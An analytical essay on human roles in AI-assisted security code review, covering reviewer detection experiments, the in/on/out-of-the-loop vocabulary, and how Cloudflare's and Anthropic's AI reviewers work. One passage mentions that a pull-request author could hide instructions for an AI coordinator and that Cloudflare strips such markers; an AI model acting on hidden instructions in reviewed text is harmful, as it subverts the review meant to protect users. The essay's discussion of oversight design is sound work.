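# Does AI-assisted security code review still need a human in, on or out of the loop?

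## Code review and the three positions a human can take in it

Security code review means checking a proposed change to a program for flaws that an attacker could exploit. It normally happens before the change is merged into the team's shared code base, and for about fifty years people did it. Programmers now hand much of the writing to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit code over many steps with little direction. They also hand a growing part of the review to AI reviewers, which read a change, report problems and in some set-ups approve or block it. A team that works this way has to decide whether a person must approve each change (in the loop), monitors the automatic process and can stop it or undo what it does (on the loop), or takes no part (out of the loop).

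*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that review used to keep pace with writing by itself, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. During 2025 and 2026, agents began producing changes faster than anyone could read them, and many teams responded by letting agents do the reading too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer, so a high count of agents that check their own work suits its business. In another vendor's survey, covered in TechRadar's *Nearly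 all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, 81% of teams admitted merging AI-generated code they did not fully understand. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but it is easier to believe that the practice is common.

Researchers disagree about where this should lead. Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can serve every purpose of review and that teams should stop requiring a human reader for routine changes. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, want people to stay at the main decision points, supervising agents rather than inspecting lines. But Monperrus would still send high-risk changes, novel designs and legally regulated code to a person, so much of the dispute is about which changes need a human and what that human should do with them.

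### One change from author to users

A change is a proposed edit to a code base. Programmers also call it a diff, after the list of altered lines, or a pull request, after the request to merge it (add it to the shared code).

Kamalı and colleagues trace how code review has changed. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM formalised the code inspection, a meeting with fixed roles and written checklists, and nothing passed until the team had verified every correction. Later research weakened the case for the meeting by showing that reviewers found most defects while preparing alone. Open-source projects, whose contributors could not meet, reviewed by email. GitHub, which launched in 2008, made the pull request the usual form of review, and during the 2010s teams began to require that automatic builds and tests pass before a human reviewer looked. Automated tools were doing part of the checking well before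 coding agents arrived, but people still decided whether to accept a change.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, lists the stages of the review process.

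- **Writing.** An engineer gives the task to Claude, which writes about 90% of the product's code. The agent runs the tests and builds the program, and another agent, which starts without the first one's working context, reads the diff. Most of the reviewing now happens here, before a pull request exists.
- **Automated tests.** A server checks style and data types, runs the tests on each platform and builds the product. A failure blocks the merge.
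- **Review.** AI reviewers look for bugs, and a separate automatic review looks for security flaws. An open finding from either blocks the merge. Whether a person must also approve depends on the risk of the change.
- **Merge.** A queue repeats the checks against the newest version of the shared code, because two changes that each pass alone can break the product together.
- **Release.** New behaviour usually reaches Anthropic's own staff first, behind a switch called a flag, and then the public in two steps.
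- **Rollback.** The author and an engineer on duty watch for trouble. They can turn the flag off at once, or revert the change, which removes it from the code.

Other teams concentrate their checks at different stages. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines, all written by the company's agent Codex, with few checks that can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that where agents work much faster than people can attend to them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is plausible for an ordinary bug in an internal product, but less so for a security flaw that an attacker has already used, because a revert closes the hole but does not recover stolen data. The stages before release therefore matter more for security than for most other kinds of quality.

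### What review is for

The standard account of why programmers review each other's work comes from *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft in the early 2010s. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Code improvement was close behind, which covers readability, consistency and the team's conventions, but not correctness. The next reasons were finding better solutions, sharing knowledge between author and reviewer, keeping track of what the rest of the team is changing, and sharing ownership of the code. Monperrus condenses the list to defect detection, enforcement of standards, knowledge transfer and team awareness.

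Reviewers' comments did not match their stated goals. Of the 570 comments Bacchelli and Bird sampled, 29% concerned code improvement and 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Five dealt with security. Without knowing how many security flaws the changes contained, we can't tell whether reviewers missed many of them, but the low count suggests that everyday review included little discussion of security. One senior developer told the researchers about reviewers who commented on formatting but missed security issues in the same code.

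Managers in the study also wanted code review to prevent anyone from making changes "secretly", a reason that bears on security more directly than they may have intended. Even a reviewer who never finds a bug serves that purpose, because a second person knows that the change exists.

Security review follows the same procedure as other code review, but the reviewer has to imagine an adversary. A password-reset function illustrates the difference. A user who has forgotten a password enters an email address. The server creates a long random token, stores it with the account and emails the user a link containing it. Anyone who opens the link can set a new password for the account the token belongs to.

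Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to let people finish a password reset on a different device. The agent writes a page that asks for the email address again and sends it to the server with the token. The server checks that the token exists and has not expired, then changes the password of the account with that address. It no longer checks that the token was issued for that address. An attacker can now request a reset for their own account, take the token from the email, submit it with someone else's address, and take over that person's account.

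Honest users always send a matching pair, so the function works for them and the logs show no errors. The tests also pass if whoever wrote them thought only of honest users. A vulnerability like this, which causes no visible fault until someone finds or exploits it, is a latent flaw, and it can survive for years. Heartbleed, a hole in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, shipped in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Everyday use eventually exposes many ordinary bugs, but it would not have exposed this one. A team's revert rate, the share of merged changes that it later has to undo, doesn't reveal latent flaws either, since nobody reverts a change that seems to work.

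Because of the adversary, the reviewer also has to ask questions that don't follow from the engineer's request. Anyone reading the request would think to check whether people can finish a reset on another device, and they can. But a person or an AI reviewer has to think beyond the request to ask what happens if the token and the address come from different accounts.

### Where the three positions come from

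In the debate on autonomous weapons, *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, clearly divided robotic weapons into those with humans in, on and out of the loop. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input. The US Air Force had already predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

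Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with the different categories in a US Defense Department directive of November 2012. Where Human Rights Watch referred to a human on the loop, the directive uses the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" and classes these as one kind of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's classification was partly similar, because it counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

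Two air-defence systems in the 2012 report show why it did so. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome receives a recommendation and must decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. Accounts conflict on C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication, an operator certifies the target. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, says that in practice the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, and that few people will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Human Rights Watch connects this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Both operators have little time, but Iron Dome needs its operator's command to fire, whereas C-RAM, by Singer's account, fires unless its operator stops it.

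The vocabulary then passed into general AI policy. On 8 April 2019, an independent group set up by the European Commission published its ethics guidelines (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The group used "in the loop" only for human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, which it said is often neither possible nor desirable. Its definition of "on the loop" was wider than the military one because it included human intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring of its operation. The group replaced "out of the loop" with "human in command", the ability to oversee a system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it.

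Kief Morris (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, applied the scheme to coding agents in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, an essay published on 4 March on the website of the software author Martin Fowler. He separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and judge the result, from a "how loop", which produces the code, tests and other intermediate products. Humans outside the loop leave the how loop entirely to agents. Humans in the loop act as gatekeepers at the how loop's innermost level and may inspect every line of code. Humans on the loop build and improve the harness, his word for the specifications, quality checks and instructions that steer the agents. A person in the loop who dislikes the output corrects the code, while a person on the loop changes the harness so that the agents produce better code next time.

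Morris uses "on the loop" differently from the way it was used in the weapons debate. He adopts the design half of the European definition, whereas Human Rights Watch used only the monitoring half. In his account, the person on the loop need not watch particular changes or be able to veto them. Three months later, Osmani used the same phrase for sampling, spot-checking and auditing, which is much closer to the older meaning.

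The meaning of "in the loop" has also broadened. On the OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes, people may review pull requests but do not have to, and agents often merge their own changes. He still writes that humans "always remain in the loop", meaning that they set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes. These tasks do not include approving individual changes. The software writer Jon Udell, whom Willison (2026) quotes, dislikes the phrase because he thinks it cedes authority to the machines. He would rather say that the loop belongs to people, who invite agents into it.

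### What happens if the human does nothing

With usage this loose, it helps to ignore the label and ask what happens to the change if the human does nothing.

The human is in the loop if a change cannot merge until a person approves it. If changes merge automatically under rules that people set, the human is on the loop when somebody has the job of watching, sees enough to form an opinion, and can stop or reverse a change while doing so still helps. The human is out of the loop when nobody has that job. A supervisor who never opens the alerts is also out of the loop in practice, for the reason Human Rights Watch gave about weapons. A builder of harnesses in Morris's sense counts as on the loop only if someone also watches what the harness lets through.

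GitLab's *Redesign how your team ships software with AI agents* (2026) also advises teams to define explicitly where reviewing ends and monitoring begins, because loose definitions erode under time pressure. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, adds that a checkpoint nobody uses is worse than none because it creates confidence where the system needs scrutiny. That reasoning is plausible, but supporting "worse than none" would require comparing teams with and without such checkpoints.

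Now send the faulty password reset through each position, and assume that the tests pass and the AI reviewer reports nothing.

With a human in the loop, the change waits until a person approves it. If the engineer who looks after the login code is away for a week, customers spend that week on the old page, which is less convenient but safe. When she returns, she may ask whose token it is and find the flaw, or she may see a row of green ticks and approve the change. This arrangement guarantees that a person decides, but how well she decides depends on her time, her knowledge of that code and how much she trusts the ticks.

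With a human on the loop, the change merges within minutes and goes out to staff and then to customers. An engineer on duty sees it in a list and watches the error rate. If he does nothing, the change stays live. He has little to notice, since the new page produces no errors and probably more completed resets. He will catch the flaw before an attacker does only if he opens the diff or a later automatic scan alerts him. He is more useful once the first report of a hijacked account arrives, because he knows what went out recently and can switch the page off. A team that sorts changes by risk might also hold any edit to login code for approval. This change would then have a human in the loop, even though most of the team's other changes merge automatically. The human's position can differ from one change to the next, so a single team can use all three in one afternoon.

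With the human out of the loop, agents write, review and merge the new page, and no one is assigned to check it or the results. The flaw lasts until another automatic check finds it or a customer's complaint prompts someone to investigate, and that person has to start with code that no colleague has read.

The last two positions look bad in this example because it assumes that the AI reviewer misses the flaw. If the AI reviewer caught the missing check and a hurried engineer did not, the merge would be blocked in all three positions, and human approval would only add delay. Which case is typical depends on miss rates, the share of real flaws that each kind of reviewer fails to report.

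### Which human, and what the human reads

A rule that a person must approve the code doesn't specify which person. Bacchelli and Bird define peer review as inspection by developers other than the author. When an agent writes the code, a team can easily count the engineer who instructed it as the human reviewer, and some teams do so on purpose. The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, and according to @IT that human may be the author.

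For the password reset, the one human would be the engineer who wanted it to work across devices. She can judge well whether the agent built what she asked for. She will try it on her phone and her laptop, with her own address, and it will work. Her request didn't mention the case of the mismatched token, and she has no particular reason to think of it now. A second person would bring a different background, perhaps years of maintaining the login code. They would also protect against an author who means harm or whose account an intruder controls, which the author's own care cannot do.

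However, two names on a change do not always mean that two people have read it. Osmani relays a developer's remark that, in reviewing an agent's pull request, they became "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". If the engineer who instructed the agent never opened the diff, her colleague's review is the first human check rather than the second.

A rule about approval also leaves open what the approver looks at. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review agent-written code, and that the human read only a structured summary of what the agents agreed on, stepping in when they flag uncertainty or when a change crosses a risk threshold. He argues that people faced with long, plausible diffs already approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass, so their reading was never worth much. That may be true of many reviewers, but a summary can only help with what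 it contains. The summary for the reset page might read: "Users can complete a password reset on another device. The server verifies that the token exists and has not expired before it updates the password." Both sentences are accurate, but the flaw is a missing check that neither mentions. A person who reads only the summary would have to notice that the check is missing without seeing the code.

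Reviewers had trouble with unreliable change descriptions before AI. Some of the Microsoft developers in Bacchelli and Bird's study found their colleagues' change descriptions of little use, and one complained that people describe one thing and do many more. But those reviewers could compare the descriptions with the diff.

Many people will end up somewhere between the two. Osmani has an agent sort incoming pull requests by risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones it considers safe, reviews the ones it considers dangerous carefully, and decides himself what to merge. He still looks at the changes, but how closely he looks depends on the agent's assessment. If the agent classifies the new reset page as a small convenience, the reviewer has only those few minutes to notice the missing check.

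## How well people find security flaws when they read code

An engineer who reads the diff of the password-reset page may still miss the security flaw in it. She has no failing test or complaint to start from, so she has to work out from the code what an attacker could do with it.

### What a reviewer looks for

Much of the work is tracing values that an outsider controls, such as a form field, to the places where they could do harm. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) used a typical case, a Java method that pastes an employee number between quotation marks into a database query. If someone enters a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true, the quotation mark ends the number early and the database reads the condition as part of the command. The query then matches every employee instead of one. Programmers call this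 SQL injection, after the query language. The reviewer finds it by noticing that outside text reaches the query unchecked.

Attackers can exploit other flaws without any unusual input. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, built a notes application for students to attack. A password protected the first note, but anyone who went straight to the note's web address could read it. To catch this, a reviewer has to work out who may use each route to the data and where the program checks for permission. The reset page has a similar weakness.

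A missing check is probably even harder to notice, because it does not appear in the diff. Braz and colleagues also used a flaw of this kind, in which software for managing staff holidays accepted a number without checking its range, and a negative number gave the user an unintended benefit. For instance, a program that subtracts the days requested from a balance would add five days if someone asked for minus five. Nothing on the screen suggests a negative number, so the reviewer has to think of it herself.

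### Detection rates in experiments

Braz and colleagues ran their study online with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed one change of about 140 lines without knowing that the study was about security. Of the 80 people whose change contained the SQL injection, 52 found it. The other 66 reviewed a change with a missing range check, and 14 of them noticed the flaw.

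The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing check. Sixty people never found their flaw, 45 of them in the group with the missing check. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to see whether people were paying attention, and some in that group mistook it for the vulnerability.

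Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to how familiar the attack is. Both flaws come from unchecked input and have similar fixes, but SQL injection appears in textbooks and popular culture, while unchecked negative numbers have no famous example. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had only one example of each flaw, so something else about those two pieces of code may explain part of the difference.

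The warning helped some people who evidently had the knowledge but weren't thinking about security. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Less is More*. They gave 150 participants a 160-line code change that registered users on a website and contained two security flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm with well-known weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions.

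| What reviewers received | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Instruction to look for security flaws | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, reviewers with no instruction made 8 of 66 possible detections (12%), and those given only the instruction made 44 of 82 (54%). The detection rate was more than four times as high, which is still a very large effect for an instruction that takes almost no effort to give. A comparison between an AI reviewer and "a human" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies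 what the human was asked to do.

Uninstructed participants' comments about the flaws they missed help to explain the effect. One had been reviewing for structure and readability. Another, unfamiliar with cryptography, assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". If the author, the reviewer and the manager all assume this, the assessment may never happen.

The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the change. Some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it. For example, a question about the strength of an algorithm does not help someone who believes, as one participant did, that MD5 is a good choice. However, with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

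Reviewers miss many security flaws even when they are looking for them. In a study from the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, researchers hired 30 people to review a small content management system for security. No reviewer found all seven known vulnerabilities, which included SQL injection. Reviewers were generally ineffective, though their results varied widely. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report anything suspicious.

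Neither experience nor education predicted who did well in the Berkeley study. Years of professional experience did not predict it in the 2021 experiment either, but people who reviewed code often, or who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code, did better. A team that sends risky changes to its most senior engineer may therefore be using the wrong criterion. Security specialists may do better, since two security engineers who tried the 2022 task beforehand found both flaws before looking at the checklist, but two people are too few to give a rate.

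These rates may understate or overstate how well people find flaws in real work. Volunteers in the two online experiments read unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and people may take more care with a product they maintain. But the changes were short and self-contained, and the flaws were well-known types, which may have made the flaws easier to find. Most people who opened the 2022 experiment never finished it, so those who did may have been unusually patient.

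There seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026, so the human baseline rests on experiments from before coding agents were in everyday use. In the closest recent study, by Yang and colleagues, 17 students attacked a running web application that had eight flaws. Students who stopped searching after early successes found 25% fewer flaws than the others. Stopping early must explain part of that gap, and attacking a website is different from reading its code. But the students also tended to keep trying the same type of vulnerability, which would hurt a code reviewer too.

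### What records of real reviews can show

Researchers who plant flaws for an experiment know how many there are to find, but records of everyday reviews usually contain only the flaws somebody noticed. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

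The paper's title overstates what this figure shows. As Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, the share of comments that are about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers detect. A reviewer who caught every defect and also made many suggestions about naming could produce the same 15%. The figure also doesn't separate security flaws from other defects. It fits the experiments in one respect, because reviewers who mostly comment on maintainability are likely to be the ones who benefit from being told to look for security flaws.

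Code reviewers can raise many kinds of security concerns. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from the OpenSSL and PHP projects and found concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. The comments alone cannot show how many flaws reviewers missed in each category.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) identified missed flaws from vulnerabilities that were discovered later. In Google's Chromium OS project, they compared 516 reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had let one through. The 58% of these reviews that caught a defect is not a detection rate, because the researchers assembled the two groups for comparison and neither group includes flaws that nobody has yet discovered. The type of flaw and the reviewing load were both associated with whether a review missed a defect.

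### Why rare flaws may be easier to miss

Every change in the experiments contained a vulnerability. Most changes in ordinary work presumably don't, and research on visual search suggests that rarity makes people miss a larger share of targets, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

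The low-prevalence effect matters outside the laboratory because the targets people most need to find are often rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

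People may miss rare targets for several reasons. After repeatedly answering "nothing there", they may begin to answer too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives this as the cause in some circumstances. They may also demand stronger evidence before reporting a target they don't expect, or their minds may wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Any of these could happen to an engineer who has just approved forty harmless code changes.

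Nobody seems to have tested the prevalence effect on code. A direct test would give reviewers a long series of changes, vary how many contained a flaw, and compare the miss rates. Until someone runs one, the 30% figure should not be applied to code review. Someone searching an image can often recognise the target by sight, but a reviewer has to understand the program and can't recognise a missing check that way. Still, the explanations for the effect concern expectation and attention more than pictures, so it would be surprising if reviewers were unaffected. The strong effect of security instructions also fits this, since being told to look for flaws suggests that there may be some. The experiments don't show whether such an instruction still works on the five-hundredth change, because each participant reviewed only one.

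If the effect does occur in code review, adding reviewers may not fix it. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in visual search, including slowing people down and having two searchers work together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, though this also increased false alarms. A software team could try something similar by planting known flaws in practice reviews and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

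### What a detection rate leaves out

The one uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log worked at a bank, where staff receive emails warning them about sensitive information in logs. That reviewer used knowledge from outside the code change. Studies that measure detection rates on unfamiliar code give reviewers little chance to use what they know about a particular product, its customers and its past incidents.

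There is some evidence that such familiarity matters. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer had never worked with that part of the code. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%. The share of useful comments also fell noticeably when a change touched 20 or more files. These figures reflect code authors' opinions about comments of every kind, so they do not show that familiarity doubles the number of security flaws found. A code author may also dismiss a correct warning because they don't understand the attack.

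A reviewer can also improve security without finding a flaw. In the reset example, a colleague who knows how customers use the product might point out that they can already open the emailed link on any device. The team could then drop the new page, which would remove the flaw. This would not count as a detection in an experiment, because the colleague never identified the missing check.

Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews at Microsoft produced alternative solutions, but they did not measure how many vulnerabilities this prevented, and neither did any of the detection experiments. The claim that people protect a product by asking whether a feature should exist is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Even if it is true, it is a weak argument for having someone read every diff, because a colleague could ask that question before the agent writes any code.

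## How an AI security reviewer works, and what it finds and misses

In experiments by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found far more security flaws when told to look for them. An AI reviewer's prompt can include that instruction for every code change, which removes one reason people miss flaws. The AI reviewer still has to understand the code, and its warnings have to be right often enough that engineers keep reading them.

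### From pull request to verdict

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that receives a diff and a request to find bugs. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, tried this early on. It got many vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system the company built instead, which has up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinator that judges their reports. Anthropic had released a similar product the month before, which it announced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The product's manual, *Code Review*, sets out much the same sequence of steps.

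Both systems begin by gathering the change and its context. Cloudflare's software collects the description, earlier comments and its own previous findings, and writes the altered parts of each file to a folder where the agents can read them. The agents can also search the rest of the code base, which matters for the password-reset page because the missing check might exist in another file. The software deletes certain formatting markers from the description because an author could use them to pass hidden instructions to the coordinator. It also leaves out files that tools usually generate, such as the lists that fix the version of each outside library. This saves a lot of unnecessary reading, but another tool would have to catch a malicious library that an attacker added to such a list.

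Several agents then read the change at once, each looking for a different class of problem. Cloudflare tells its security agent to report injection, ways around login or permission checks, passwords and keys left in the code, weak cryptography, and unchecked input from untrusted sources. The agent also has a list of things not to report, including theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions and problems in old code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompt, because developers soon learn to ignore a stream of speculative warnings.

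The reviewer then tests each finding. Anthropic's product checks candidates against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false positives. Suppose an agent reports that the reset page accepts any valid token with any address. Testing that report means following the token through the program to see whether another function compares the two, which would make the warning wrong. At Cloudflare, the coordinator tests the findings, dropping speculation and quibbles and opening the source code when a finding is uncertain.

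The system then merges duplicate reports and ranks the rest by severity. Anthropic has a separate label for bugs that predate the change. The company describes one case in which its reviewer, while checking a change to the TrueNAS storage software, found an older bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. Cloudflare's security agent might not have reported that bug, because it is instructed to ignore old code that the change doesn't affect.

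Anthropic's product only comments on a change. Its result always counts as neutral, so it can't block a merge unless the team writes its own rule that reads the findings. Cloudflare's system approves a change if it has only suggestions to make, or if it gives some warnings but finds no risk to live services. It withdraws its approval when several warnings form a pattern, and it blocks the merge if any finding is critical. A person can override it by commenting "break glass". Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, at least with the models available at the time.

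A reviewer can also report no findings because it did little or no reviewing. If Anthropic's review crashes, runs out of time or reaches the customer's monthly spending cap, nothing in the product stops the change from merging. Cloudflare gives its security agent five minutes and lists it only for the highest of three risk tiers. A change of up to 100 lines in up to 20 files reaches that tier only if a file's path suggests that the file is related to security. The reset page would probably qualify, since it handles passwords. A 30-line page for downloading invoices might not, even if it let anyone download any customer's invoice.

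In April 2026, Cloudflare also used cheaper models to search for flaws than to make the final judgment. The security agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, while the coordinator, which judges reports, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. This makes sense if false alarms are the main worry, but the stronger model may never examine a flaw that the security agent overlooks.

### What the companies' own figures measure

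Anthropic reports that 16% of its pull requests used to get substantive review comments and that 54% do now. Its AI reviewer finds issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines (7.5 per change on average) and in 31% of changes under 50 lines (0.5 on average). Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells, and it has not published the data behind them.

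The share of changes that get comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure how many of the comments concerned security, or how many flaws would otherwise have reached users. In one encouraging case, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

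The figure of less than 1% covers only the findings that the reviewer reported, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed. A reviewer that reported one obvious bug a month and was always right would score 0% while missing nearly everything. The figure may also understate false positives. Engineers can click buttons to rate each comment useful or wrong. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the figure comes from those ratings, but if it does, a bad warning that an engineer ignores without clicking isn't counted as wrong.

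Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 pull requests and produced 159,103 findings. The security agent produced 11,985 of these and rated 484 (4%) critical. Cloudflare writes that this was the highest share of critical findings for any agent, but its table lists 6,460 critical findings out of 74,898 for the code-quality agent, or nearly 9%. Engineers used "break glass" to override the system on 0.6% of pull requests. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because most of the other 99.4% may never have been blocked, and an engineer who obeys a mistaken warning doesn't need to override it.

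An average review costs $15–25 at Anthropic and takes about 20 minutes, while Cloudflare's averages $1.19 and typically finishes in under four. Measuring how many more flaws the more expensive system finds would require running both on the same changes, with flaws that were planted or discovered later, but neither company reports such a test.

### What an alarm means when flaws are rare

A reviewer's false alarms and misses need separate counts. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a security flaw, and the AI reviewer catches 70% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would raise 14 true alarms and 49 false ones, and miss 6 flawed changes.

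An engineer who opens one of those 63 alarms has a 22% chance of finding a real flaw. The reviewer wrongly flags only one clean change in twenty, but there are 49 clean changes for every flawed one, so false alarms outnumber true ones. The false-alarm rate may be higher than 5% for a reviewer that doesn't test its findings. In a post on scanning code for vulnerabilities, Cloudflare warns that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any.

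The team could adjust the reviewer to report fewer or more possible flaws. In the table, which is also hypothetical, the second row shows the reviewer with an added verification step, which removes nine in ten false alarms but also discards two real flaws. The third row shows a reviewer that reports anything suspicious.

| Illustrative reviewer | True alarms | False alarms | Missed flaws | Alarms that are real |
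|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, flags 5% of clean changes | 14 | 49 | 6 | 22% |
| The same, with a verification step | 12 | 5 | 8 | 71% |
| Catches 90%, flags 15% of clean changes | 18 | 147 | 2 | 11% |

Engineers would probably like the second reviewer best, and it would score well on a measure like Anthropic's, but it also misses the most flaws. The third is the safest on paper, though that depends on someone reading 165 warnings carefully to find 18 real problems. People who see about eight false alarms for every real problem may stop trying.

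In the same example, the first reviewer flags nothing in 937 changes, and 6 of those, about 0.6%, are flawed. Before the review, 2% of changes were flawed, so a clean result cuts the risk by roughly two-thirds. That reduction is useful, but whether it justifies merging all 937 without a human reading them depends on how much damage the six flaws could do.

### What outside researchers have measured

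*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When a reviewer proposed specific replacement code, the researchers checked whether the merged version had moved closer to the proposal. By this measure, developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 53.7% and 16.7%.

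The researchers sampled 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply and found that 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code. In another 24%, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the warning may have been right even though the developer didn't want the proposed code. The adoption rate therefore understates how often an AI reviewer identifies a real problem.

Projects adopted about as many suggestions from AI agents as from people, even though the agents' adoption rate was lower. They adopted about 14,600 of the agents' 88,011 suggestions and 14,500 of the 25,673 from people. For defects, they adopted roughly 5,500 suggestions from agents and 330 from people, but this overstates the agents' lead because people often describe a defect without writing the replacement code. Still, a project that switched off its AI reviewer because of the 16.6% adoption rate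 would lose many fixes along with the unhelpful suggestions.

These conversations end in November 2025, before Anthropic released its product, and GitHub doesn't record which version of an agent wrote a comment. The gap between 28.7% incorrect and Anthropic's "less than 1%" could come from better models, the verification step, or different measures, since the 28.7% is a share of rejected suggestions with replies and Anthropic's figure is a share of all findings.

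*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, MSR 2026) examines pull requests written by coding agents. Those with comments only from automated reviewers were merged 45.2% of the time, against 68.4% for those with only human comments. The researchers also examined 98 pull requests from the AI-only group that were closed without merging. They counted comments with keywords for serious matters, such as crashes, security or performance, as signal and the rest as noise. In 60% of these 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal.

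The paper concludes that noisy feedback contributes substantially to pull requests being abandoned, but its evidence doesn't establish this. It measured noise only in the abandoned pull requests, so the merged ones may have had just as much. Maintainers' lack of interest could also explain the result, since they are unlikely to comment on a change they don't care about, and that change is likely to be abandoned whatever the AI writes. And a good review should sometimes lead to a bad change being closed.

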